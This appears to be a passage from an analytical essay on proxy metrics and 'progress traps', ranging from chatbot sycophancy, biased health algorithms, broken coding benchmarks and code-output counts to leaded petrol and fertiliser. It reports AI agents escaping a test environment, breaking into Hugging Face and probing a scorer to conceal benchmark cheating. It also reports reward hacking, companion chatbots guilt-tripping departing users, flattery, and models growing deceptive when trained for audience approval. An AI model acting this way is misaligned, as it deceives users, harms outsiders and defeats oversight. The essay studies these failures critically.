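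The other part was a four-week trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned them text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, along with personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic.

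On average, people ended the trial slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. Those who used it longest each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked more. Phang and colleagues found that people who were lonelier at the start had more emotional conversations. Only 981 of the 2,539 recruits finished, and those who left may have reacted differently.

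The voices provide better evidence because the researchers assigned them at random. People spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral one and 4.4 with text. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that users of the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower than text users on emotional dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5. So the most engaging design kept people using it longest without making the average user more dependent. The adjustment makes this comparison less reliable because the voice affected how long people talked. The advantages of voice also faded with heavy daily use.

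### Companion chatbots

General assistants mostly sell help with tasks, while companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI sell a relationship with an invented character. Fang and colleagues cite figures showing that people spend about four times as long with companions as with ChatGPT, and that Character.AI handled 20,000 queries a second. They also cite studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness in the short term, and others in which Replika users came to feel that they had to meet the chatbot's needs.

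Chai Research has openly described optimising its app for time spent. In a 2023 paper, Irvine and colleagues described how the company trained a reward model on signals from users' behaviour and used it to discard replies that were unlikely to keep them talking. This is a version of the best-of-n sampling that Gao and colleagues studied, but it selects for continued conversation instead of quality. In A/B tests, conversations became up to 70% longer and over 30% more users stayed with the app. Irvine and colleagues did not test whether those users were better off.

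Attachment can also keep people from leaving. In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In more than a third of cases, the chatbot answered with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty or hinted at something they would miss. In experiments, such messages increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mostly because users were curious or annoyed rather than enjoying themselves. One of the six apps, designed for wellbeing, sent no manipulative messages, so a companion chatbot can work without them.

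The most serious accusations come from lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had spent months talking to one of its characters. She alleged that the company had deliberately designed its product to make children dependent on it and that this led to his death. The company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided her claims. In 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility.

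The chat records in such cases show what the chatbot wrote. They cannot establish what the boy would have done without it, or whether a particular training metric produced the replies. Lawmakers in California and New York have already passed rules for companion chatbots. Researchers have so far documented that some companies optimise for time spent and that some apps make it hard to leave. How often this leads to serious harm is unknown.

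### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Older tests for sycophancy, such as whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, have become too easy for recent models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a sycophancy rate of 0% in 22 of 24 combinations of model, test and prompting method, and interprets this as a limit of the tests. The other two rates were 3.3% and 6.7%, which suggests about 30 questions per combination. With so few questions, a test could easily miss a true rate of several per cent.

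Tests still find a great deal of flattery about people's conduct. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) collected 57,000 answers from ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They asked each model the same questions through its consumer app and through the interface programmers use.

One measure avoids the coin-toss problem. Each model judged the same conflict twice, once as told by each side, and counted as sycophantic if it cleared both people. Tossing a coin for each judgement would clear both in 25% of cases. DeepSeek cleared both in 43% of cases in the app and 82.3% through the API.

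DeepSeek's result on that measure was an exception, because models were generally more sycophantic in the apps than through the programmers' interface. The largest difference was an odds ratio of 7.56, which would raise a rate of 50% to 88%. Klem and Peters cite a review finding that 96% of 113 studies relied mainly on the programmers' interface, so published figures may understate what ordinary users see. They could not identify why the apps were more sycophantic, but apps often add their own instructions to make the conversation warmer.

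Sycophancy has not declined steadily from one model version to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Google's Gemini 2.0 models, 1.83 for the 2.5 generation and 1.48 for the third. OpenAI's models improved on one measure in an earlier study that Klem and Peters discuss, where overt praise in long conversations was less than half as intense with GPT-5 as with GPT-4o. Rankings also depend heavily on the test. Gemini was the most sycophantic model on one benchmark and the least on another.

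Developers now say they aim for something other than immediate approval. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it cares more about whether people accomplish what they came for than about how much time they spend, and that it also pays attention to whether they return. In January 2026, when it announced advertising in ChatGPT, it repeated that it does not optimise for time spent. The same month, Anthropic published principles instructing its Claude models not to flatter users or encourage unhealthy reliance. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* reports that both companies responded to the *Science* study by pointing to their work on sycophancy.

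Outsiders cannot check these statements, because the companies do not publish how they weight their reward signals. Return visits are also a doubtful replacement for thumbs-up clicks. People may return because an assistant is useful, but in Cheng and colleagues' experiments participants were also more willing to return to the chatbot that flattered them.

### Warmth, choice and imitation

A colder assistant could also do harm, because people often need encouragement. Someone who is grieving or ashamed may get more from a kind answer than from a blunt one. Cheng and colleagues give some reason to think that developers can keep assistants kind. When they rewrote the same answers in a friendlier style, participants' judgments of their own conduct did not change. Those judgments depended on whether the AI endorsed the conduct. Warmth and endorsement may be harder to separate in practice, because,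 as Klem and Peters note, there is evidence that making a model warmer can also make it more sycophantic.

Another defence is that adults can choose the assistant they like. OpenAI planned to offer several personalities for this reason, and when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, enough users protested that it brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Their attachment was genuine, and we shouldn't assume that all of them were being harmed. But choice protects people only if they can recognise flattery, and participants who praised the flattering chatbot's objectivity apparently could not. Choice also doesn't protect the person waiting for an apology, who has no say in which assistant the other person uses.

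Some sycophancy may also come from imitating human text, since people online often talk to others who share their views. In 2022 Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that large models agreed with users' opinions about as often before training on human feedback as after it. The blogger nostalgebraist later ran a similar test on OpenAI models that had not had such training and found no sycophancy. Williams and colleagues thought it unclear how much each source contributes.

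In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering through a new round of training on the same underlying model, a change that imitation alone does not easily explain. The update also included fresher data, so users' clicks were not the only possible cause. Whatever causes the flattery, developers who reward approval have little reason to expect training to remove it, because raters and users often prefer the flattering answer.

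## AI systems judged by cost, test scores and output counts

Organisations also judge AI systems by numbers that don't depend on whether users like the answers. Hospitals have used software that ranks patients by expected spending, AI developers compare their models by test scores, and software firms count changes to their code. These numbers can also diverge from the goal they are meant to measure.

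### Spending as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so software picks out the patients at highest risk. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, which ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care. The product covered 70 million patients a year, according to slides on the study from SCAN Health Plan, an American insurer.

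Cost is a natural choice because very sick people tend to need expensive treatment and insurers already have the bills, but spending also depends on how much care people get. Suppose two patients have the same diabetes and heart disease. One sees her specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other lives far from a clinic, misses appointments and costs $7,000. A programme that admits everyone above $10,000 will take only the first. In the United States, Black patients have less access to care, so less is spent on them than on equally sick White patients.

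As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. If the number of places stayed the same, the bias excluded more than 60% of the Black patients who should have received help.

The software did its assigned job of predicting costs well. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that its predictions were equally accurate for Black and White patients. A hospital that compared them with its later bills would have found nothing wrong, and a more accurate forecast of spending would not have helped. Unlike in adversarial failure, the cost measure was misleading without anyone having to game it.

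Obermeyer and colleagues also trained their own models on different targets. Black patients made up about 14% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and about 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that combined predictions of health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

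Later research suggests that the problem extends beyond one product. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, developers often design such tools to predict spending. It also argues that more information can make a model worse when its target is a proxy. For example, data showing that a patient lives next to a hospital might improve a spending forecast but move him up the list even though he is no sicker than anyone else. However, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the 2019 findings came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre and may not apply elsewhere.

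This case meets most of the four-part test. The software met its metric, and changing the metric reduced the disparity, so the choice of metric was a cause. Serious harm is likely, although the study measured how sick patients were and who qualified for help and did not follow what happened to those who did not qualify. Those patients had no part in buying the software, so the harm was also an externality.

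But abandoning the proxy was not especially difficult, because a hospital can change what the software predicts and keep both the software and the programme. This was therefore a correctable proxy failure, not a progress trap. It is unclear how many health systems have made the correction. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reports that there was still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking such models for bias.

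### Coding tests that rejected correct answers

AI developers compare coding models by their scores on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of problems that are marked automatically. One of the standard sets was SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024 with 500 problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, the model receives a real report of a fault or missing feature, along with the code as it stood before the repair, and writes a change. The change must pass all of a set of tests that the model cannot see.

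OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified by having experts remove faulty problems from an older set. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were the models' fault, the company had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of these problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

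Most of these tests required details that the problem didn't mention. In one case, the tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used another name failed. Other tests checked for extra work. One problem was based on a change that repaired three faults. Its description mentioned only one, but the tests covered all three.

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that a strong model had struggled with. It amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole set. If the rest were sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, only a little above the best score at the time.

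A model can pass an unfair test if it has seen the answer. The problems and their solutions are public, and every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of them from memory. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the problem description did not mention, and in its written reasoning, the model recalled this parameter from the software's release notes. Higher scores near the top of the scale could therefore reflect better recall rather than better programming.

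OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. If so, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some had tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass, which meant the errors could now raise scores as well as lower them.

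Both benchmarks used tests from real projects, where programmers had written each test to check a specific change. Replacing one benchmark with the other therefore left much of the problem unsolved.

The known damage is mostly wasted effort and misplaced confidence. The harm could be greater, because OpenAI also uses such results in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that guides its decisions about safe release, and a misleading score could contribute to a bad decision. But OpenAI gives no example of this, and it needed only an announcement to drop both benchmarks. Flawed coding benchmarks therefore do not meet the test for a progress trap, because the known harm is not serious and the benchmarks were easy to abandon.

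### Counting code instead of finished software

Within a company, managers are more likely to count what programmers produce. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told his engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged *pull requests*. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the firm from January 2024 to April 2026.

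The firm reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Not all of this was due to AI. When the researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate of AI's effect was a 1.46-fold increase. Some other methods gave smaller estimates, and developers had chosen when to start using AI.

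He and colleagues checked whether people were gaming the target by splitting one change into several. They found the opposite, as the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The additional work included proportionally more new features and bug fixes, and extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. A public target does not always lead people to fake the number, at least when a new tool helps them reach it honestly.

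The target did not measure review. Pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person commented fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. So far the firm has not had to undo a larger share of its changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this measure would miss code that works today but that nobody will understand well enough to repair in two years.

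*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. The review rate for pull requests without detectable AI use stayed at about 80%. The rate for those with AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people may account for much of it. But reviewers wrote fewer comments per line on all kinds of code, so they may be reading less closely even where the review rate is stable.

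Pull requests are also several steps away from anything a customer uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers to follow the gain through those steps. They matched people who adopted AI tools with similar people a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone. A commit is a recorded bundle of changes, and a release is a version packaged for use.

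| What they counted | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A manager who counted commits would report a gain of 180%, while one who counted releases would report 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work that each step still needs, such as reviewing code and preparing a launch. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, this value gives the formula

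output = (½ · code⁻³ + ½ · human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same then raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. More new apps appeared in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any. MIT Sloan's summary of the paper also reports no matching rise in downloads or user reviews. A growing share of new apps had hardly any users. These apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data don't show which. The marketplace data also exclude software that companies write for their own use.

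Output counts do not qualify as a trap under the four-part test on current evidence. The firm met its metric, but the studies found no serious harm, and much of the extra code may simply be wasted. This could change if unreviewed code starts to cause failures. The firm might then find it hard to return to human review because it would have far more code than its reviewers could read.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

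In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure the cybersecurity skills of AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. About 700 agents took part, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*.

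OpenAI allowed two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research to investigate on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the attack was mainly meant to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Cotra told Axios that the agents kept coordinating after they found the answers (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). They turned their attention to the scoring system, which might catch them cheating. According to iTnews, the specific check they were trying to understand did not exist.

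These conclusions are not certain. The investigators relied heavily on AI to analyse more than 70,000 messages from the agents, and could not rule out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had lied.

The computer scientist Brad Knox considers the lack of an extra penalty for cheating one probable reason for what the agents did. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a *Fortune* article, describes an analysis by Knox and two co-authors. An agent that could not solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or OpenAI caught it cheating. Suppose a pass earns 1 point, a failure earns 0, and cheating escapes notice one time in ten. Admitting failure then earns nothing, while cheating earns 0.1 points on average. Deducting 0.2 points for detected cheating would lower that average to 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.08, so admitting failure would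 score higher.

An evaluation score does not by itself change a model, so the tendency to cheat probably came from earlier training. Financiarul also describes an experiment in which Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting known loopholes. The model then became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in one cybersecurity exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment. *CheatBench* (2026) tested agents on ten kinds of task and found that current agents often cheat, though the results depended on how the task was framed and which tools the agents could use.

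Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. The break-in was serious, but the known damage was limited. Hugging Face reported that the intruders had reached only a limited set of customer assets, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It found no unauthorised software release and no affected public files, as Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* notes. Given METR's finding, pursuit of the test score was a likely cause of the break-in, and that score did not count harm to outsiders.

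Training agents on results without regard to how they got them is the strongest candidate for a progress trap among these cases. Developers have come to depend on this practice because simply adding more human text to a model's training now brings smaller gains. They run tens of thousands of these training exercises at once and leave much of the monitoring to other AI models. The break-in was not a progress trap, because a score that OpenAI has to throw out is little success and the company could stop the evaluation.

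## Why the harm is noticed late and is hard to undo

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described how societies come to depend on a technology before they understand its effects on them, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. At first the technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its effects to justify changing it. The blog post *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary of this stage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time people know the effects, change has become slow and expensive.

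The harms that are noticed late are not always the ones that are hard to undo. Scientists warned about leaded petrol before it went on sale, but it took a century to disappear. For over 40 years, nobody suspected that the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, but governments agreed to limit them 13 years after the first warning.

### Why knowledge comes late

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on several decades of environmental and safety regulation, observes that people usually expect an innovation's benefits, which arrive quickly and go to particular buyers and sellers. The harms tend to be unexpected, delayed and spread over everybody.

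The simplest reason a harm is noticed late is that it takes a long time to appear. Asbestos usually takes decades to cause cancer, so a factory that followed its workers' health for ten years would have found hardly any cases. By contrast, OpenAI took only days to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, because the flattery was visible in its answers.

A harm can also be too small to notice in any one person. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. No parent or teacher could detect that in one child. But if everyone in a population with an average IQ of 100 lost 2.6 points, the share scoring below 70 would rise by about half, from about 2.3% to 3.4%.

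Other harms fall on people who never chose the product. A child who lives beside a busy road is not a customer of the oil company, so her illness doesn't affect its sales figures or customer surveys.

Finally, somebody has to measure the harm. A company that optimises a metric sees the gains within days because it has built instruments to record them, but there may be nobody recording the losses. Once a pollutant has spread everywhere, researchers also have no unexposed group for comparison.

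### Why change becomes expensive

The harm is also hard to undo because people arrange other things around a technology, which Collingridge called entrenchment. For example, if a town builds its suburbs on the assumption that everyone has a car, taking the cars away would require new bus lines, shops and houses.

Products that connect people are also hard to leave because each user's choice depends on everyone else's. In 2023 Bursztyn and colleagues found that many American college students were using TikTok even though they would have preferred it not to exist. On average, the students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed, but would have paid $28 for most people at their university, themselves included, to leave together.

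Investment also makes it harder to change course. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* reviews Collingridge's work on this problem. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its *control cost*, and found it highest for large projects that take a long time to build and need specialised equipment, such as nuclear power stations and the space shuttle.

Suppose a country can get the same electricity from one large plant for $90 million or from ten small ones for $100 million. If the plan proves to be a mistake, the country loses another $80 million on the large plant but only $10 million on the small ones. If the probability of a mistake is p, the expected cost in millions of dollars is 90 + 80p for the large plant and 100 + 10p for the small ones, so the small plants are the better choice once p exceeds one in seven. The country can choose without knowing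 what the mistake will be, which is why Collingridge recommended flexible choices over better forecasts.

Forecasts can help to entrench a technology. In what Collingridge called the *hedging circle*, planners overestimate the demand for electricity to be on the safe side and build more power stations. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, so the forecast seems to have been right.

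### Leaded petrol, 1921 to 2021

An engine knocks when some of its fuel ignites at the wrong moment, which wastes power and can damage the engine. On 9 December 1921, Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol prevented knocking. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that the team already knew of other additives and that lead was not technically the best. But a penny's worth of lead treated a gallon. In 1923 Midgley calculated that the company could capture a fifth of the market and earn about $36 million a year. It sold the product as "ethyl", a name that left out the lead and was easy to confuse with ethyl alcohol, a rival additive.

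Before leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923, scientists at several universities warned Midgley and his superior, Charles Kettering, about it. One of the scientists, Charles Kraus, had worked on the compound for years and called it "a creeping and malicious poison". The US Public Health Service also asked whether it might endanger the public. Midgley replied that the company had considered the question very seriously, although it had collected no experimental data.

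In October 1924, workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the additive began to hallucinate and became violent. Five of them died within a week. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned its sale. Midgley poured the liquid over his hands in front of reporters to show that it was harmless, though he had needed time off the year before to recover from lead poisoning.

The government's Bureau of Mines then published a reassuring study of animals that had breathed exhaust fumes. The bureau's contract gave General Motors control over the results and the date of publication. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading expert on industrial disease, objected that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and not let lead dust build up.

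The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson described the dilemma more than 50 years before Collingridge. In a speech of April 1925, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he correctly predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed. When he spoke, leaded petrol was still fairly easy to abandon, because it had been on sale for only two years and several places had already banned it.

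At a government conference that May, the companies argued that they had no alternative to lead. The Public Health Service appointed a committee, which found probable signs of lead in the blood of garage workers but did not investigate alternatives, according to Kovarik. In 1926 the service concluded that leaded petrol posed no immediate threat to the public. Kovarik considers the industry's claim that it had no alternative deceitful, because companies were already selling petrol blended with alcohol. It is less certain that these blends could have supplied the whole market at a similar price.

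Leaded petrol soon accounted for about 90% of American sales. For decades the leading authority on its safety was Robert Kehoe, who ran an industry-funded laboratory. Collingridge used the term "Kehoe problem" for a field dominated by a few experts, and Genus and Stirling note that Kehoe's work led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Kehoe had found lead in Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic and took this as evidence that such levels were natural, but the villagers were using lead-glazed pottery. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that the typical American's body contained about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. A later review, *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, reports that lead in airborne particles was 100 to 2,600 times the natural level when leaded petrol use peaked.

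The US Environmental Protection Agency first proposed limits on lead in petrol on health grounds in February 1972. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, few published studies supported the proposal, and the agency had trouble finding scientists who would defend it in public. The agency argued that the law allowed it to act without irrefutable proof. At about the same time, there was also a practical reason to limit lead, because it ruins the catalytic converters that car makers were about to install to clean exhaust gases.

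Some of the best evidence appeared only when lead was already being phased out of gasoline. As refineries used less of it between 1976 and 1980, the average level in Americans' blood fell by 37%, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, as Annest and colleagues reported in 1983. In 2005, Lanphear and colleagues combined seven studies of children and associated a rise from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre with a loss of almost four IQ points, and a further rise to 20 with a loss of about two more. The loss per microgram was therefore greatest at levels that doctors had once considered safe. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a 2022 systematic review, also lists high blood pressure, kidney disease, stroke and early death among the effects in adults.

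American regulators cut the lead in petrol by about 90% in 1985 and banned leaded petrol for cars from 1996. The European Union followed in 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

Leaded petrol meets all four parts of the test for a progress trap. Its makers judged additives by how cheaply they suppressed engine knock, and lead did well on that measure. Lead also poisoned people, which the measure did not take into account. A company that had considered health would have had reason to choose another additive. By the 1970s, refineries and hundreds of millions of engines depended on leaded petrol.

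### Unforeseeable, unexamined or discounted

An effect can be unintended without being unexpected. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness and warns the patient not to drive. The doctor does not want the drowsiness but knows that it may come. The title of the American sociologist Robert Merton's essay *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936) refers to effects that people did not expect. He gave five causes:

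- **Ignorance.** People lack the knowledge they would need to predict the effect.
- **Error.** They misjudge the situation, often by assuming that what worked before will work again.
- **Immediate interest.** They want the first result so much that they do not consider later ones.
- **Basic values.** They act because a principle seems to require it and do not ask what will follow.
- **Self-defeating prediction.** A public forecast changes people's behaviour, and so the forecast fails.

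Ignorance can excuse designers, at least when nobody could have known better. The chemists who developed the refrigerants that later damaged the ozone layer valued them because they were not flammable or toxic. Scientists did not establish that the ozone layer protects life from ultraviolet radiation until 1934, four years after the first patents on these refrigerants.

General Motors had less excuse for not foreseeing the harm. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison, and the company could easily have tested the exhaust before selling the fuel. Nobody in 1922 could have predicted the loss of a few IQ points at low exposure, since convincing studies of that effect date from the 1970s. Two of the causes Merton listed, error and immediate interest, fit the company's failure to test the exhaust.

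By 1925 the companies had received explicit warnings and had seen workers die, but they continued because the product was profitable. Frank Howard of Standard Oil also appealed to basic values when he told the conference that "present day civilization rests on oil and motors". His audience could agree with him without denying the danger.

More research would have helped with the low-level effects, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the companies from selling a poison they had been warned about. They needed a reason to act on what they knew, such as a ban or the prospect of paying damages. The same is true of at least some of the harm from Facebook's ranking, since employees had warned in internal documents that the weights promoted bad posts.

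The evidence about what designers knew is usually incomplete. It comes from letters and memos that survive, often because of a lawsuit or a leak, and historians pay more attention to warnings that proved correct than to those that did not. A warning is also weaker evidence if only one employee saw it. Outside experts and a government agency gave many warnings about leaded petrol.

### Fertiliser, a trap that feeds billions

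Synthetic fertiliser is much harder to give up than leaded petrol, which had modest benefits and was not the only way to prevent knocking. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air, and a factory was producing it by 1913. Plants need nitrogen to grow, and until then farmers had supplied it mainly with manure, mined deposits and soil-enriching crops such as beans. Erisman and colleagues estimated that synthetic nitrogen was feeding 48% of the world's population in 2008, or more than three billion people.

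The Consilience Project uses fertiliser as its main example of an innovation with far-reaching side effects. Crops take up only about half of the nitrogen that farmers apply. Much of the rest washes into rivers and the sea, where it feeds algae. When the algae die and rot, they use up the oxygen that fish need. By 2008 Diaz and Rosenberg had counted more than 400 such "dead zones" along the world's coasts. Some of the nitrogen also escapes as nitrous oxide, which over a century warms the climate more than 250 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

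In 2011 Sutton and colleagues estimated that nitrogen pollution did €70–320 billion of damage a year in the European Union, more than the extra income farmers got from nitrogen fertiliser. This comparison makes fertiliser look worse than it is, because the damage includes pollution from traffic and power stations, and farm income greatly understates what food is worth to people who would otherwise go hungry.

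Fertiliser as a whole almost certainly does more good than harm, but some doses can still do more harm than good. In an invented example for one field, each dose costs the farmer $50 and does $60 of damage to other people.

| Dose | Value of extra grain | Farmer's gain | Gain after damage to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $400 | $350 | $290 |
| Second | $200 | $150 | $90 |
| Third | $70 | $20 | −$40 |

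The farmer buys all three doses because each one is profitable. Fertiliser then brings society a total gain of $340. A ban would forfeit that gain, but two doses would bring $380. The farmer buys too much because he pursues yield and income and does not pay for the damage. In practice, the right amount is harder to find because the damage depends on the soil, the weather and the distance to the nearest river.

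A technology can therefore be a progress trap even if it does more good than harm. The definition requires serious harm and difficulty in giving the technology up, and fertiliser meets both conditions. The definition still excludes most useful things. Almost all of them have drawbacks, but most do not do damage on this scale, and people can usually stop using those that do without risking famine. Calling fertiliser a trap describes the position its users are in and does not imply that Haber should have withheld his discovery.

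Even when a society cannot give up a harmful technology completely, it can often use less of it. Sri Lanka's government banned imports of synthetic fertiliser in the spring of 2021, partly to save foreign currency, and farmers had little time to prepare. Rice harvests fell sharply, and the government began to reverse the ban that autumn. Denmark instead reduced its use of synthetic fertiliser gradually, through limits on fertiliser and rules for storing and spreading manure. According to Dalgaard and colleagues (2014), the country's nitrogen surplus fell from about 170 kilograms per hectare to below 100 in 30 years.

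### What competition adds

A company that wants to act on a warning may still hesitate if its rivals won't act too. Suppose two oil companies sell petrol at the same price, and removing the lead would cost each of them a cent a gallon. The first to remove it would lose customers to the other, although both could manage if they changed together. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge also thought that competition makes rivals so committed to one technology that they only try to improve it and stop exploring alternatives.

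El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated a related pressure with AI. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between two versions of each text. They then trained each model on the versions the majority preferred. In one variant, they also trained the model to predict the audience's reasons.

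GPT-4o then checked the texts for false or harmful content. The table shows the results for the variant with reasons. A win rate of 50% would mean that the audience liked the trained and original models equally.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Share of texts with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
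| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

In five of the six cases, the model became more popular and less truthful, despite instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Both models also used more populist language in the campaign statements and encouraged harmful behaviour more in the posts.

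The paper's headline figures make its results sound more dramatic than they are. The largest, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

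Only one check involved people, and it covered Llama's sales pitches. They preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This confirms that training made the pitches more persuasive to people as well. Few pitches contained false claims, however, so they cannot explain most of the improvement.

The simulation is better evidence about optimising for an audience's choice than about competition. During training, each model's texts competed only with each other, so no honest rival lost customers to a dishonest one. A monopolist that trained a model to sell as much as possible might get the same result. Competition matters once a firm notices the problem, because a monopolist can afford to correct it and a firm with close rivals may not be able to. El and Zou did not test this. Their argument that markets push firms towards deception depends on the ordinary economic point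 that the firm keeps the extra sales while the public bears most of the harm.

### Hindsight and the ozone layer

These examples cannot show how often societies detect harm in time, because people choose them knowing they ended badly. Henderson's warning looks right today, but critics have also predicted disasters that never came.

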